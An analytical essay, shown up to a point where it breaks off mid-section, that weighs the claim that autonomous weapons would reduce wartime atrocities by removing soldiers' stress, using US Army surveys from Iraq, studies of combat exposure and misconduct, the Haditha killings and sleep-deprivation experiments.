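# Would Removing Human Stress Reduce Wartime Atrocities? The Evidence

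## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some engineers and ethicists argue that such weapons could make war less cruel. They reason that combat leaves soldiers frightened, exhausted and angry, and that this is partly why soldiers murder civilians and abuse prisoners. On this view, an army that gave some of its soldiers' work to machines, which have no such feelings, should commit fewer crimes.

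The Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin set out the version of the argument that others usually repeat in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Pfaff, writing from the US Army War College, agreed with proponents in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (2020) that machines do not suffer from the anger and frustration that give rise to war crimes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still presents the absence of fear, anger and battlefield stress as a main part of the case for autonomy.

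The question is somewhat urgent because governments are about to draft rules. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons but not to negotiate a treaty, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news service Jurist, and states have put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

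Arkin's argument is about results, but many people oppose autonomous weapons whatever the results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, measured this kind of opposition separately, as the conviction that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Evidence about civilian deaths could not settle that dispute. Other objections do depend on results. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller (2023) describes and disputes the objection that machines will never comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding and cannot feel compassion. Critics who make this objection agree with Arkin that emotion affects how soldiers behave in battle, but they think it restrains soldiers, while he thinks it contributes to atrocities.

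### Kinds of harm, kinds of stress, kinds of weapon

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded. An atrocity is deliberate grave violence against these people, such as American soldiers' shooting of villagers at My Lai in 1968. A violation is any breach of that law, from needless damage to property up to atrocity. In a mistaken killing, the shooter or the system mistakes a protected person for a lawful target, which need not be a crime. For example, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 because they believed a warplane was attacking them.

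Stress can mean acute fear, fatigue, anger, or the strain that accumulates over months of deployment, and these conditions bear on these harms in different ways. Anger can give a soldier a motive to hurt somebody, whereas fatigue can cause harm without a motive, as when a tired gunner misreads a screen. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) lists rage and revenge among the reasons soldiers kill unnecessarily, and lists errors from fatigue separately. Research on soldiers also uses two measures that are closely related to stress but distinct from it. Combat exposure is a count of the events a soldier reports, such as being shot at or seeing comrades killed. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) usually means a score on a symptom checklist, not a doctor's diagnosis.

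Other possible causes lie outside the individual soldier. Unit climate is what a unit's leaders and members tolerate, encourage and punish in practice. Command pressure is any order, target, incentive or signal from above that pushes soldiers towards violations. Rules of engagement are a military's own instructions on when its members may use force.

Horowitz sets out distinctions that the US Department of Defense drew in 2012. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets after activation. A human-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but a person can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that a person has selected. Some arguably autonomous weapons are old. Guns that defend ships against missiles have an automatic mode for when more missiles arrive than the crew can handle. Israel's Harpy, a loitering missile, detects and destroys a certain type of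 radar, whether it is on a military base or on top of a school. If "select" is defined loosely enough, homing munitions have qualified since the Second World War. Because weapons like these target missiles and radars, even long experience with them provides little evidence of how an autonomous weapon would perform in an inhabited village.

A remotely operated weapon, such as a Predator or Reaper drone, is fired by a person at a distance. The distance removes the danger to the operator but does not prevent tiredness or anger. AI decision support is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve. That human still experiences whatever stress the job brings, and may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Neither is an autonomous weapon, but evidence about both is relevant to the argument because each changes only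 part of the soldier's situation.

### Arkin's six reasons

Arkin gives six reasons for expecting that robots may one day behave better than soldiers. Half of them concern stress.

One of Arkin's reasons is that a robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in the doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal, but a robot can wait, and a commander can sacrifice it. Another reason is that designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgement. Arkin quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer, who says that fear and hysteria are always latent in combat and push people towards criminal behaviour. Arkin also points to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe and neglect or distort whatever contradicts it. He cites the *Vincennes* as a case where this was believed to have played a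 part, and argues that robots need not be vulnerable to it.

The remaining reasons would hold even if soldiers were perfectly calm. Robots will eventually have better sensors than human eyes and ears, including radar that penetrates walls. Before firing, they can combine information from more sources than a human can, and do it far faster. A robot teamed with soldiers could also monitor everyone's conduct and report what it recorded, which might by itself discourage crimes. Arkin was still making the monitoring argument ten years later in a newspaper article, *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020).

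These reasons give little support to a link between stress and atrocity, because most of them concern mistakes rather than deliberate cruelty. Arkin says freedom from self-preservation matters when the identification of a target is uncertain, so it would guard against mistaken killing. Scenario fulfilment is also a theory of error. Better sensors and faster processing help a weapon hit the right target, but they do not stop a person who means to hit the wrong one. Only the absence of anger and fear, and the monitoring, bear directly on deliberate cruelty. If monitoring works, it would do so by raising the chance that soldiers are caught, not by reducing their stress, and the robot would not need to carry a weapon.

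So only one of the six reasons connects removing stress to a fall in atrocities. The others may be good reasons, because fewer mistaken killings would be a large gain and technology may well reduce mistakes more readily than malice. But evidence that it reduces mistakes would not establish that it reduces massacres, which needs separate evidence.

### Better than soldiers, within limits

Arkin's standard is that robots should outperform human soldiers "in their ethical capacity under comparable circumstances", with fewer civilian casualties and less damage to property. He does not expect them to behave perfectly, so a critic cannot refute him just by showing that an autonomous weapon would sometimes kill the wrong person, as soldiers also do. Even a long record of soldiers' crimes does not help his case until someone shows that machines in the same situations would have done less harm.

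In 2010 he called the remaining problems daunting. Engineers would have to turn treaties and battlefield ethics into something a machine can use in real time, guarantee that its behaviour stays within those limits, and make it able to distinguish combatants from noncombatants. They would also need ways to correct the system after a breach and to establish which people are responsible for its actions. His laboratory had designed an "ethical governor", a control module that *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as containing international law and the rules of engagement for a given operation.

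Three years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin narrowed the claim further. He described the laboratory's work as baby steps and its prototype as a proof of concept that had run in simulation. He wrote that machines would reach the better-than-human standard, "but not soon and not easily". He expected them to do so chiefly in highly specific situations, where they would supplement human troops. He thought a ban was premature but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and he warned that careless use could make existing violations worse.

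One of these limits applies to the kind of war in which the human failures behind Arkin's argument are best documented. He expected ethical robots to be useful in wars between states and said that they were not a short-term goal for the counterinsurgency campaigns of the day. Yet much of his evidence about soldiers' misconduct comes from Iraq and Vietnam, including the 2006 US Army survey that supplies most of his figures. In those wars soldiers faced an enemy without uniforms, in and around people's homes, where telling fighters from civilians is hardest for both soldiers and software.

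### Eleven explanations for war crimes

Arkin also lists eleven possible reasons why troops go on committing war crimes. He drew them from a US Army legal handbook, articles in the *Marine Corps Gazette* and a book by Hugo Slim on the killing of civilians. The right-hand column, which is not Arkin's, marks whether each reason is a form of stress.

| Explanation in Arkin's 2010 list | A form of stress? |
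|---|---|
| Heavy losses on one's own side, leading to revenge | In part: grief and anger |
| High turnover of commanders, leading to weak leadership | No |
| Dehumanising the enemy with derogatory names | No |
| Poor training or inexperience, including in the law of war | No |
| No clearly defined enemy | No, though it may feed fear |
| Unclear orders, which troops may misinterpret | No |
| Shortage of personnel, which puts stress on those who remain | Yes |
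| Youth and immaturity | No |
| An overpowering sense of frustration | Yes, close to anger |
| Pleasure from the power of killing | No |
| Outside pressure, for example to produce a high body count | No |

On a generous reading, this list includes three forms of stress. Only the item on the shortage of personnel uses the word "stress", and that item is missing from the shorter list in Arkin's 2013 essay. Most of the remaining items describe how an army recruits, trains, commands and rewards its people.

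The number of rows does not show how much each cause contributes, however. Frustration might lie behind more killings than the other ten causes together, or behind hardly any. Causes also combine. Suppose that a platoon loses two men to a mine, its new lieutenant cannot control it, and that evening some of its members shoot a farmer in anger. It may be that the farmer would have lived if the soldiers had not been angry, and also if the lieutenant had been competent. The shares of killings that belong to different causes can therefore add up to more than 100%, so a long list of organisational causes does not rule out a large share for anger.

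Autonomy might also remove some causes of atrocities that are unrelated to stress, such as soldiers' youth or pleasure in killing. Arkin makes this broader point about a second list from Slim, of twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war. The list includes genocidal thinking, revenge, punishment, profit, strategic usefulness, recklessness and accident, and Arkin remarks that such forms of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. That may be so, but several of these reasons can motivate the people who give the orders. A government that wants to terrorise a province into obedience could use autonomous weapons to do it. Demands for a high body count also come from people who would still be in charge if machines replaced the infantry.

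### Three premises and the evidence each needs

The claim about stress holds only if stress causes a substantial share of atrocities, machines lack the states that lead to them, and nothing equally harmful replaces those states.

The premise that stress causes abuse needs more support than proof that stressed soldiers behave worse. That correlation could also arise through confounding, where some other factor produces both the stress and the abuse. Soldiers in the hardest fighting are likely to be angrier than others, but they may also search more houses, meet more hostile civilians and serve under sergeants who ignore abuse. If the searches and the sergeants cause the harm, calmer soldiers in the same place would behave much the same. Abuse may also cause stress, since a man who has beaten a prisoner may be in a worse state afterwards because of it.

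Testing the claim means comparing what soldiers did under stress with what the same soldiers would have done in the same village without it. Nobody can observe the second case, so researchers approximate it. They can adjust for combat exposure and other factors they have measured, but not for those they have missed. They can compare units that saw similar fighting under different leaders, or one force before and after a change in its rules. In a laboratory, they can randomly assign people to lose a night's sleep. This deals with confounding, but it replaces the atrocity with a harmless stand-in, such as pressing a button in a simulated shooting. In surveys, researchers mostly count lesser violations, such as kicking someone, because atrocities are rare and people hide them. Those violations may not have the same causes as a massacre.

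Even a proven cause can account for a modest share of the harm. Take an invented force of 1,000 soldiers, of whom 200 are very angry. Forty of the angry soldiers hit a civilian (20 per cent), and so do 80 of the other 800 (10 per cent). Anger goes with double the risk. Now suppose that the link is wholly causal and that the angry soldiers calm down. Twenty of them would hit somebody instead of forty, and the total would fall from 120 to 100. The attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear with the cause, is 20 out of 120, or one sixth. In general, if *p* is the share of soldiers who are angry and *R* is their risk divided by everyone else's,

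attributable fraction = *p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1)),

which here gives 0.2 / 1.2. Many studies report an odds ratio instead of *R*: the odds in one group (40 to 160) divided by the odds in the other (80 to 720), which comes to 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. When the outcome is common the odds ratio lies further from 1 than the ratio of risks, so a reader who confuses the two will overrate the effect.

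The share that matters for Arkin's argument is even smaller, because autonomous weapons would take over only some of what soldiers do. Horowitz observes that responsible militaries would not use a machine to handle prisoners if it could not treat them as the law requires. If so, people would continue to guard prisoners, and whatever part stress plays in their abuse would remain.

Showing that machines feel no fear is not enough to support the premise that they lack the relevant states, because fear harms civilians through the behaviour it produces, and software can behave similarly for other reasons. Pfaff describes a decision-support system that some American units in Iraq used to choose the safest convoy routes from reports of attacks. It recommended a road on which a convoy was then attacked and soldiers died. The road had been among the most dangerous in the area, so convoys had stopped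 using it, and the resulting lack of recent attack reports made it look safe. The system was under no stress, yet its recommendation was a confident misreading of partial evidence, much like the failure that Arkin attributes to stressed crews. To support the premise, engineers would therefore have to test whether a system's judgements hold up in the confusion where people's judgements fail. They would also have to consider the people around the machine. Arkin defines autonomy as the ability to engage a target without additional human intervention "after having been tasked to do so", and the person who does the tasking can be furious, exhausted, or calm and intent on a crime.

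The hardest question to settle is whether something equally harmful would replace the harm that was removed, because answering it requires comparing the total harm done by machines and by soldiers on the same missions, including every new source of harm. Horowitz reports an example from opponents of the weapons, in which a soldier may take pity on an enemy who is about to surrender, while a machine would carry out its order. Pfaff worries that if nobody is held responsible for a machine's errors, commanders will learn to blame the machine for their own, until the rules no longer restrain people either. Arkin himself lists, among the counterarguments to his position, that armies may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse an order, and that robots may make it easier to go to war. In the invented force above, calming every angry soldier prevented 20 of 120 assaults, so a new source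 of harm that added 20 equally serious ones would cancel the whole gain.

Direct evidence for such a comparison has been scarce. Horowitz wrote in 2016 that convincing evidence on these empirical questions was hard to gather because the weapons generally did not yet exist. By November 2026, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, was saying that autonomous weapons technology had reached the battlefield (quoted in Løvold). Even with the weapons deployed, the comparison would also need records of what human units did in similar places with similar orders. Most of the usable evidence therefore concerns people, and the largest body of it is soldiers' own reports of their anger, combat experience and treatment of civilians.

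## What do surveys of soldiers show about anger, combat and mistreatment?

In the late summer of 2006, a US Army research team asked 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq whether they had mistreated civilians. The Army had sent a Mental Health Advisory Team to Iraq every year since 2003, but this was the first to ask about battlefield ethics. Arkin took most of his figures on misconduct from the team's report, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), which the U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General issued.

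The Los Angeles Times reported in *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* that about 10% of the troops admitted abusing noncombatants or damaging their property. Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, said that mistreatment of civilians was "nearly twice as likely" among soldiers who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or showed signs of a mental health problem in screening as among those who reported little anger.

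The same soldiers may account for much of all three results, because those who have seen heavy combat are more likely than most to be angry and to have symptoms. The team did not publish an analysis that separated the three factors, so the results don't show that each one doubles the risk on its own.

The 10% figure is also hard to reconcile with counts published later. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that of 1,320 soldiers surveyed in 2006, 173 (13%) had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily, 77 (6%) had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily, and 490 (37%) had insulted or cursed one. The percentage for property damage alone is therefore higher than the 10% given for damage and abuse combined. The Army's next report adjusted its percentages for rank, sex and time in Iraq, and a similar adjustment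 may explain the gap.

### Less combat, but no less misconduct

Another team repeated the questions in the autumn of 2007 and analysed answers from 2,195 soldiers. The U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) compares the two years and adjusts the percentages to describe a male junior soldier nine months into his tour.

| Reported at least once | 2006 | 2007 |
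|---|---|---|
| Coming under attack or ambush | 66.2% | 52.2% |
| A roadside bomb or booby trap exploding nearby | 70.2% | 52.3% |
| Hostile reactions from civilians | 56.2% | 44.2% |
| Insulting or cursing noncombatants | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| Damaging property unnecessarily | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Hitting or kicking a noncombatant unnecessarily | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Own unit "modifying" the rules of engagement | 10.0% | 7.4% |

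Eleven of the 33 kinds of combat event on the questionnaire became clearly less common, and none became more common. Soldiers did not treat civilians any better. The only significant change in conduct was that fewer soldiers said their units modified the rules of engagement. Damage to property rose, but the increase was just short of significant (p = 0.054).

This comparison is the closest thing to a natural experiment in the Army's surveys. If danger by itself made soldiers abusive, abuse should have fallen when the danger did. However, the share of soldiers who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress also hardly changed, at 17.9% in 2007, so the flat rate of abuse is consistent with the view that distress causes abuse, whatever its source. The comparison is also rough, because the two teams surveyed different soldiers while the war was changing. By 2007 almost a quarter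 of the soldiers lived at outposts, which may have changed how often they dealt with civilians.

Distress and misconduct were clearly linked in the 2007 sample. This link could arise because troubled soldiers tend to spend more time off base and so have more chances to mistreat somebody, so the researchers compared soldiers who all spent 24 hours a week off base. Of those with a positive mental health screen, 19.1% had damaged property unnecessarily, compared with 9.9% of the others. The figures for insults were 48.4% and 26.5%. Time off base therefore does not explain away the link, although the comparison did not control for what happened to the soldiers there. An Army summary by Boyce (2008), *Army Announces Fifth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) Assessment*, reports the same overall pattern for both years, with soldiers who had anger or mental health problems significantly more likely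 to report unethical behaviour.

The timing of misconduct within a tour also gives some support to the idea that distress plays a role. Soldiers admitted more violations the longer they had been in Iraq, up to about the ninth month, and fewer after that. Combat explained the rise, since extra months made no difference once the researchers controlled for combat experiences, but it did not explain the decline. Mental health problems also eased towards the end of the tour, and the U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General thought this was probably because soldiers were looking forward to going home. The decline in violations therefore fits a change in mood better than a change in danger. However, the researchers did not follow individual soldiers through a whole tour, so differences between units could have produced part of this pattern.

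The findings on repeat tours are evidence against a link between stress and mistreatment. Among sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, 18.5% of those on a second tour and 27.2% of those on a third or fourth screened positive for a mental health problem, but the researchers found no relationship between the number of tours and misconduct. However, only 129 soldiers were on a third or fourth tour, and most of them were non-commissioned officers, whose age and responsibilities may have restrained them.

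### Twenty-eight admissions in one brigade

Warner and colleagues, most of them Army doctors and psychologists, tried to distinguish causes that the 2006 survey had not separated. They randomly selected 500 soldiers from an infantry brigade of about 3,500 serving a 15-month tour in Iraq, and 421 of them completed an anonymous questionnaire. The brigade had by then taken a course in battlefield ethics, after which reported misconduct fell.

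The researchers counted soldiers as having mistreated noncombatants if they admitted that in the previous three months they had unnecessarily damaged a noncombatant's property or unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant. They scored combat exposure from 0 to 45 by asking how often soldiers had experienced each of 15 kinds of event, and the average score was 11.8. They used standard checklists to identify probable PTSD and depression. The table uses odds ratios to show how strongly each factor was associated with mistreatment, before and after adjusting for the other factors and for age, sex, rank, education and earlier deployments.

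| Factor | Odds ratio before adjustment | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 4.22 | 1.00 (p = 0.994) |
| Depression | 3.65 | 2.88 (p = 0.051) |
| More than 20 hours a week off base | 2.89 | 1.11 (p = 0.832) |
| Combat exposure, per point | 1.08 | 1.07 (p < 0.0001) |

Eight of the 42 soldiers with probable PTSD (19%) admitted mistreatment, compared with 20 of the other 379 (5%). But the soldiers with probable PTSD had also seen more combat, and after adjustment for combat exposure they were no more likely to admit mistreatment than the others.

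The figure for combat is small because it covers only one point on a 45-point scale. Each point multiplies the odds by 1.07, so 20 more points multiply them by 1.07²⁰, or about 3.9. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week off base scored about 11 points higher on average than those who did not (19.1 against 8.2), a difference that would on its own roughly double the odds.

Warner and colleagues concluded that their findings countered the common belief that PTSD causes misconduct, but that conclusion rests on very few cases. Only 28 soldiers admitted mistreatment, and the analysis included nine factors, which leaves about three cases for each. A common statistical rule of thumb is about ten. The published counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 10 for the unadjusted odds ratio for PTSD. If the adjusted estimate is no more precise, its interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.4,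 so PTSD might more than halve the odds of mistreatment or more than double them. The odds ratio for depression, 2.88, narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance but is still weak evidence of an effect, so the study does not show that mental health is irrelevant.

Combat may also lead to abuse partly by causing PTSD. If so, a model that adjusts for PTSD would leave out that part of combat's effect, and 1.07 would understate the total. The figure for combat barely changed with adjustment, which suggests that little of its effect passes through PTSD or depression as the checklists measured them. But the PTSD measure only separated soldiers who scored at least 50 from those who scored less, so a soldier with 49 points counted as not having PTSD. The combat score was much finer and may have picked up some of the distress that this cut-off missed.

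For the question of autonomous weapons, the study's largest gap is that its questionnaire did not measure anger separately. PTSD is a lasting disorder, but a soldier with no disorder can fly into a rage an hour after an ambush. Warner and colleagues themselves connected their finding on combat with veterans' accounts of intense and sometimes uncontrollable rage after horrific events. The study can therefore be evidence against PTSD as a cause without ruling out the anger that Arkin has in mind.

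### Rage or opportunity?

Combat exposure might predict mistreatment because combat enrages soldiers, but it might equally be because the soldiers who see the most combat have the most chances to mistreat people.

There is some evidence that rage contributes to mistreatment. *How Helpful is Anger when Soldiers Return from Combat?*, in Public Health Post, describes research showing that anger is a common response to traumatic events during combat. In the 2007 survey, the Army's researchers found nine events that could each, by itself, explain why soldiers insulted civilians more as their tours went on. They included coming under ambush or sniper fire, handling human remains, seeing dead or badly injured Americans, and facing a threat when the rules of engagement forbade a response. These are mostly experiences of danger, death and frustration rather than routine contact with civilians. But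 the researchers tested this only for insults, and a patrol that comes under sniper fire has usually also been among local people.

Warner's combat score may partly measure soldiers' opportunity to mistreat civilians. One of its 15 events is clearing or searching homes and buildings, which 27% of the soldiers had done and which gives them a chance to damage property inside. Another is hostile reactions from civilians, which a soldier's own abuse might provoke. The adjustment for time off base only partly accounts for differences in opportunity, because it separates soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside from everyone else but does not distinguish guarding a convoy from searching homes.

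Combat exposure also depends heavily on where the Army sends a soldier's company. In the 2007 survey, a soldier's company explained 45.2% of the variation in combat experiences. Soldiers in the same company share a district, a commander and an idea of what they can get away with. If the worst-led companies were also in the districts with the most combat, some of the effect of bad leadership would appear as an effect of combat in Warner's model, because it did not adjust for company. With 28 cases in 20 companies, two or three bad companies could shape the result.

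Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, came closer to measuring anger. They compared how strongly aggression, particular combat experiences and PTSD predicted unethical conduct. Aggression had a standardised effect of 0.30, meaning that a score one standard deviation higher on aggression was associated with 0.30 standard deviations more unethical conduct, with the other predictors held constant. The effect was 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for PTSD.

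Aggression was by far the strongest predictor, and PTSD again hardly mattered. But an effect of 0.30 leaves most of the differences between soldiers unexplained. If the predictors were unrelated to one another, it would correspond to 9% of the variation in unethical conduct. PTSD could also do harm through aggression, by making soldiers quicker to lose their tempers. Its own effect would then be close to zero in a model that includes aggression, but treating PTSD would still help.

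Aggression differs from anger in that it is a way of behaving, which a soldier may have had before the war, rather than an emotion that combat can provoke. Wilk and colleagues asked whether unethical conduct might be a proxy for aggression. If it is, the strong link between the two is partly a link between two descriptions of the same behaviour. For Arkin's purposes, it may not matter whether the aggression began before or during the war, because a machine would have none. But this would be an argument for replacing aggressive soldiers, which an army could also do by screening its recruits.

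The result for witnessing atrocities is even harder to interpret. Seeing an atrocity may horrify or enrage a soldier, or lead him to believe that nobody will be punished. It may also indicate that he belongs to a unit where atrocities happen.

*The Effect of Combat Exposure on Soldiers' Ethical Attitudes* (Blanc, 2012) found a larger role for distress. Among 1,382 Canadian soldiers, combat exposure was related to ethical attitudes entirely through psychological distress. Combat seemed to matter because of its effect on soldiers' minds, which is close to what Arkin's argument requires. But when Blanc tried to replicate the result with 819 different personnel, combat exposure also had a direct effect. Blanc also measured attitudes rather than behaviour. The Army's researchers chose to analyse behaviour in 2007 because attitudes are often a poor guide to it.

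The attitudes in the American surveys support this. The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* reports that in 2006 fewer than half of the soldiers (47%) and of the Marines (38%) thought that troops should show noncombatants dignity and respect. More than a third of each group would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Pollock thought such feelings were normal in people who had watched their friends get hurt, and she credited their leaders with keeping them from acting on those feelings. Whether or not she was right about the leaders, far more soldiers held these views than admitted to abusing anybody.

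### Revenge and the killings at Haditha

When people blame anger for atrocities, they most often mean anger at the loss of comrades. On 19 November 2005, a roadside bomb in the Iraqi town of Haditha killed a US Marine. Marines from his unit then killed 24 Iraqis, including women and children, some beside a car and others in their homes.

Revenge can hardly be a sufficient explanation for the mistreatment, although the order of events makes it an obvious one and Arkin puts revenge for heavy losses first in his list of reasons for war crimes. Losses were common. The Sun Journal reported that in the 2006 survey, 62% of soldiers and 66% of Marines knew someone who had been seriously injured or killed, or had a casualty in their own team. Even if everyone who admitted mistreatment had suffered such a loss, about five in six of the people with such losses admitted none. The surveys do not, however,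 separate losing a close friend from knowing someone who was injured, and losing a close friend is much worse.

Commentators on Haditha have also blamed the institution. A piece in America Magazine, a Jesuit publication, argued that the main contributing factor was a policy of "force protection", which had been building for years and led officers and troops to see protecting their own people as their overriding duty. It also said that light penalties, a failure to prosecute, and leaders who demonise the enemy make atrocities more likely. This was an opinion, not the result of an investigation, but it is compatible with revenge as a motive, since a bomb can make troops angry and years of lax discipline can remove what would have stopped them from acting on that anger.

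Haditha is a fairly good case for supporters of autonomous weapons. If a machine had been driving through the town, the bomb would have destroyed some equipment, and there would have been no dead friend to avenge and no squad there to do it. Force protection would also have been less of a concern, with fewer people to protect. The argument applies however much of the killing was due to anger or to discipline, because the machine would have replaced the men. But it depends on what the machine had been ordered to do in a town full of suspected insurgents, and on whether anybody would have investigated afterwards.

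One case cannot show how often revenge leads to killing. Researchers would need to compare how units behaved in the days before and after a loss, and how similar units behaved that lost nobody. In the Army's surveys, soldiers reported only whether certain things had ever happened during a tour, or in the previous three months, so the results cannot show whether a soldier who kicked a civilian did so before or after his unit lost someone.

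### How much would calmer soldiers prevent?

Suppose, despite all these doubts, that anger really does double the risk of mistreating civilians, and that a third of soldiers are very angry. The formula for the attributable fraction then gives

(1/3 × 1) / (1 + 1/3 × 1) = 0.25.

Removing the anger would prevent a quarter of the cases at most, and three quarters would remain.

This is an illustration, not an estimate. The doubled risk is rounded up from Pollock's "nearly twice", which compares very angry soldiers with those who had little anger and leaves out everyone in between. The share of soldiers who were very angry, one third, is invented. If two thirds were very angry, or if one third were and their risk was triple, the result would be 40%. For any given pair of numbers, the result is a ceiling because the calculation treats the whole link between anger and mistreatment as causal and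 assumes that all the anger goes away.

Published figures on other kinds of distress lead to similar results. In 2007, 17.9% of soldiers screened positive for a mental health problem, and they were about 1.9 times as likely as other soldiers to have damaged property unnecessarily. If that link were entirely causal, solving every mental health problem would prevent about 14% of the damage. On the same assumption, the unadjusted counts from Warner's brigade imply that eliminating PTSD would prevent 21% of mistreatment and eliminating depression would prevent 30%. These two percentages can't be added because many soldiers had both conditions, and the PTSD figure falls to zero if the adjusted result is right. None of these calculations makes distress the main source of mistreatment.

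A defender of Arkin could reasonably reply that the surveys measured how angry or unwell soldiers were in general, over weeks, while an assault depends on how angry a soldier is in the minute before it. A man who is calm on most days can lose his temper at a checkpoint. Perhaps nearly all the kicks and blows came in moments of rage, including those from soldiers who would have scored low on any questionnaire about anger. The share of violations that require momentary anger could then be far above 25%, and a machine that never loses its temper would prevent all of those.

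No survey of this kind can rule that out. But the reply replaces a claim about soldiers worn down by combat with a broader one about a capacity for rage that almost everybody has. The evidence that high-anger soldiers are twice as likely to offend does little to support the broader claim, which needs evidence about what soldiers felt at the time. Rage also explains hitting people better than it explains other violations, such as smashing a door, which a soldier may do in a fury or because his squad always does it.

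### What soldiers will admit to

All of this evidence depends on soldiers reporting their own offences. The surveys were anonymous, and Warner's team had soldiers seal their answers in envelopes and put them in a locked box, but many would still have had reason to keep quiet. When the 2007 team surveyed 397 soldiers from the brigade that Warner later studied, 6.1% admitted hitting or kicking a noncombatant unnecessarily, and 8.6% said they had seen a member of their unit brutalise or mistreat one. The closeness of these figures makes the answers look somewhat more plausible, since one might expect a much wider gap if soldiers were hiding nearly everything they did. This is only a rough check, because several people can witness one incident, and other incidents may have no witness who would mention them.

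Some soldiers may conceal a larger share of their offences than others, which could distort the comparisons. The questions were about force or damage "when it was not necessary", which left each soldier to judge what was necessary. A depressed man who feels guilty may confess to a kick that a more cheerful man has forgotten or considers justified. Distress would then appear to cause misconduct when it only made soldiers more likely to report it. An enraged soldier may have thought every blow was necessary, which would hide part of the effect of anger. The Army's researchers acknowledged that nobody had validated these questions.

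The order of events is uncertain too. Warner's checklist covered symptoms over the past month, while the questions about conduct covered the past three. Some soldiers may therefore have developed their symptoms after they mistreated someone, and perhaps because of it.

A more serious problem is that the offences are mostly minor. The questions about soldiers' own conduct covered insults, damage to property, and hitting or kicking, but not killing civilians or torturing prisoners. Of Warner's 28 soldiers, 21 had damaged property and 14 had hit or kicked someone, so seven had done both and half of the 28 had only damaged property. These are violations, but very few would count as atrocities.

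The surveys don't show whether stress plays a larger or smaller part in atrocities than in minor violations. It might play a larger part if only extreme rage can overcome the ordinary reluctance to kill a child. It might play a smaller part because, while one angry man can kick a civilian in a second, killing a family usually takes several people who join in or stand by, and keeping it quiet takes more. In 2006 only 44% of soldiers said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

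The samples are also narrow. Apart from the Canadians in Blanc's study, the soldiers were Americans in Iraq between 2006 and 2008, in a volunteer army that officially forbade the conduct they reported. Blanc knew of only three earlier empirical studies of combat exposure, mental health and self-reported violations, all from the US military. Soldiers' anger would probably explain much less of the harm in a force whose commanders order attacks on civilians.

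The surveys contain almost nothing about mistaken killing. The closest they come is a 2007 question about whether sleepiness had led to an accident or mistake that affected the mission. Soldiers averaged 5.6 hours of sleep a day, while people need seven or eight to keep thinking at their best. Junior soldiers who were short of sleep reported more of these mistakes, but officers who were short of sleep did not. The U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General suspected that these officers failed to notice how much it was affecting them. If tired people are poor judges of their own performance, keeping people awake and testing them is a better way to measure the effects of fatigue than a questionnaire.

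## Do experiments show that fatigue, fear and anger cause worse decisions?

Experiments largely avoid the confounding that weakens the surveys because researchers create the stress themselves, at least in milder forms. Sleep loss is the easiest stress to create, since an army can keep its cadets awake.

### What exhausted soldiers stop doing

*Fatigue and its Effect on Performance in Military Environments* (Miller, Matsangas and Shattuck, 2007) describes one of the harshest tests, a nine-day field exercise in which the British researcher Diana Haslam allowed one platoon no sleep, another an hour and a half a night and a third three hours. The platoon without sleep was militarily useless after 48 hours. Half of the soldiers on an hour and a half lasted the nine days, and the three-hour platoon finished the exercise. By the end, scores on tests of vigilance and thinking had fallen to half their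 starting level, while physical performance had hardly changed. A badly tired soldier can therefore be almost as capable of using force as a rested one but much less able to judge when to use it.

Shorter periods without sleep impair performance less, and on some tasks almost not at all. *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making* (Harrison and Horne, 2000), an older review, pointed out that researchers had favoured simple, monotonous tasks, which are sensitive to sleep loss mostly because they are dull. Sleep-deprived people did as well as usual on complex logical tasks with clear rules, apparently because the tasks interested them and they tried harder.

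Quick judgements that do not follow a stated rule seem more vulnerable to sleep loss. The University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (2009) describes an experiment in which cadets and other participants sorted items into categories twice, 24 hours apart. The 28 who slept in between improved from 74% correct to 78.3%, while the 21 who stayed awake slipped from 73.1% to 70.7%. These changes differ by 6.7 percentage points, but nearly two thirds of that is improvement that the sleepless group missed, and their loss of accuracy was small.

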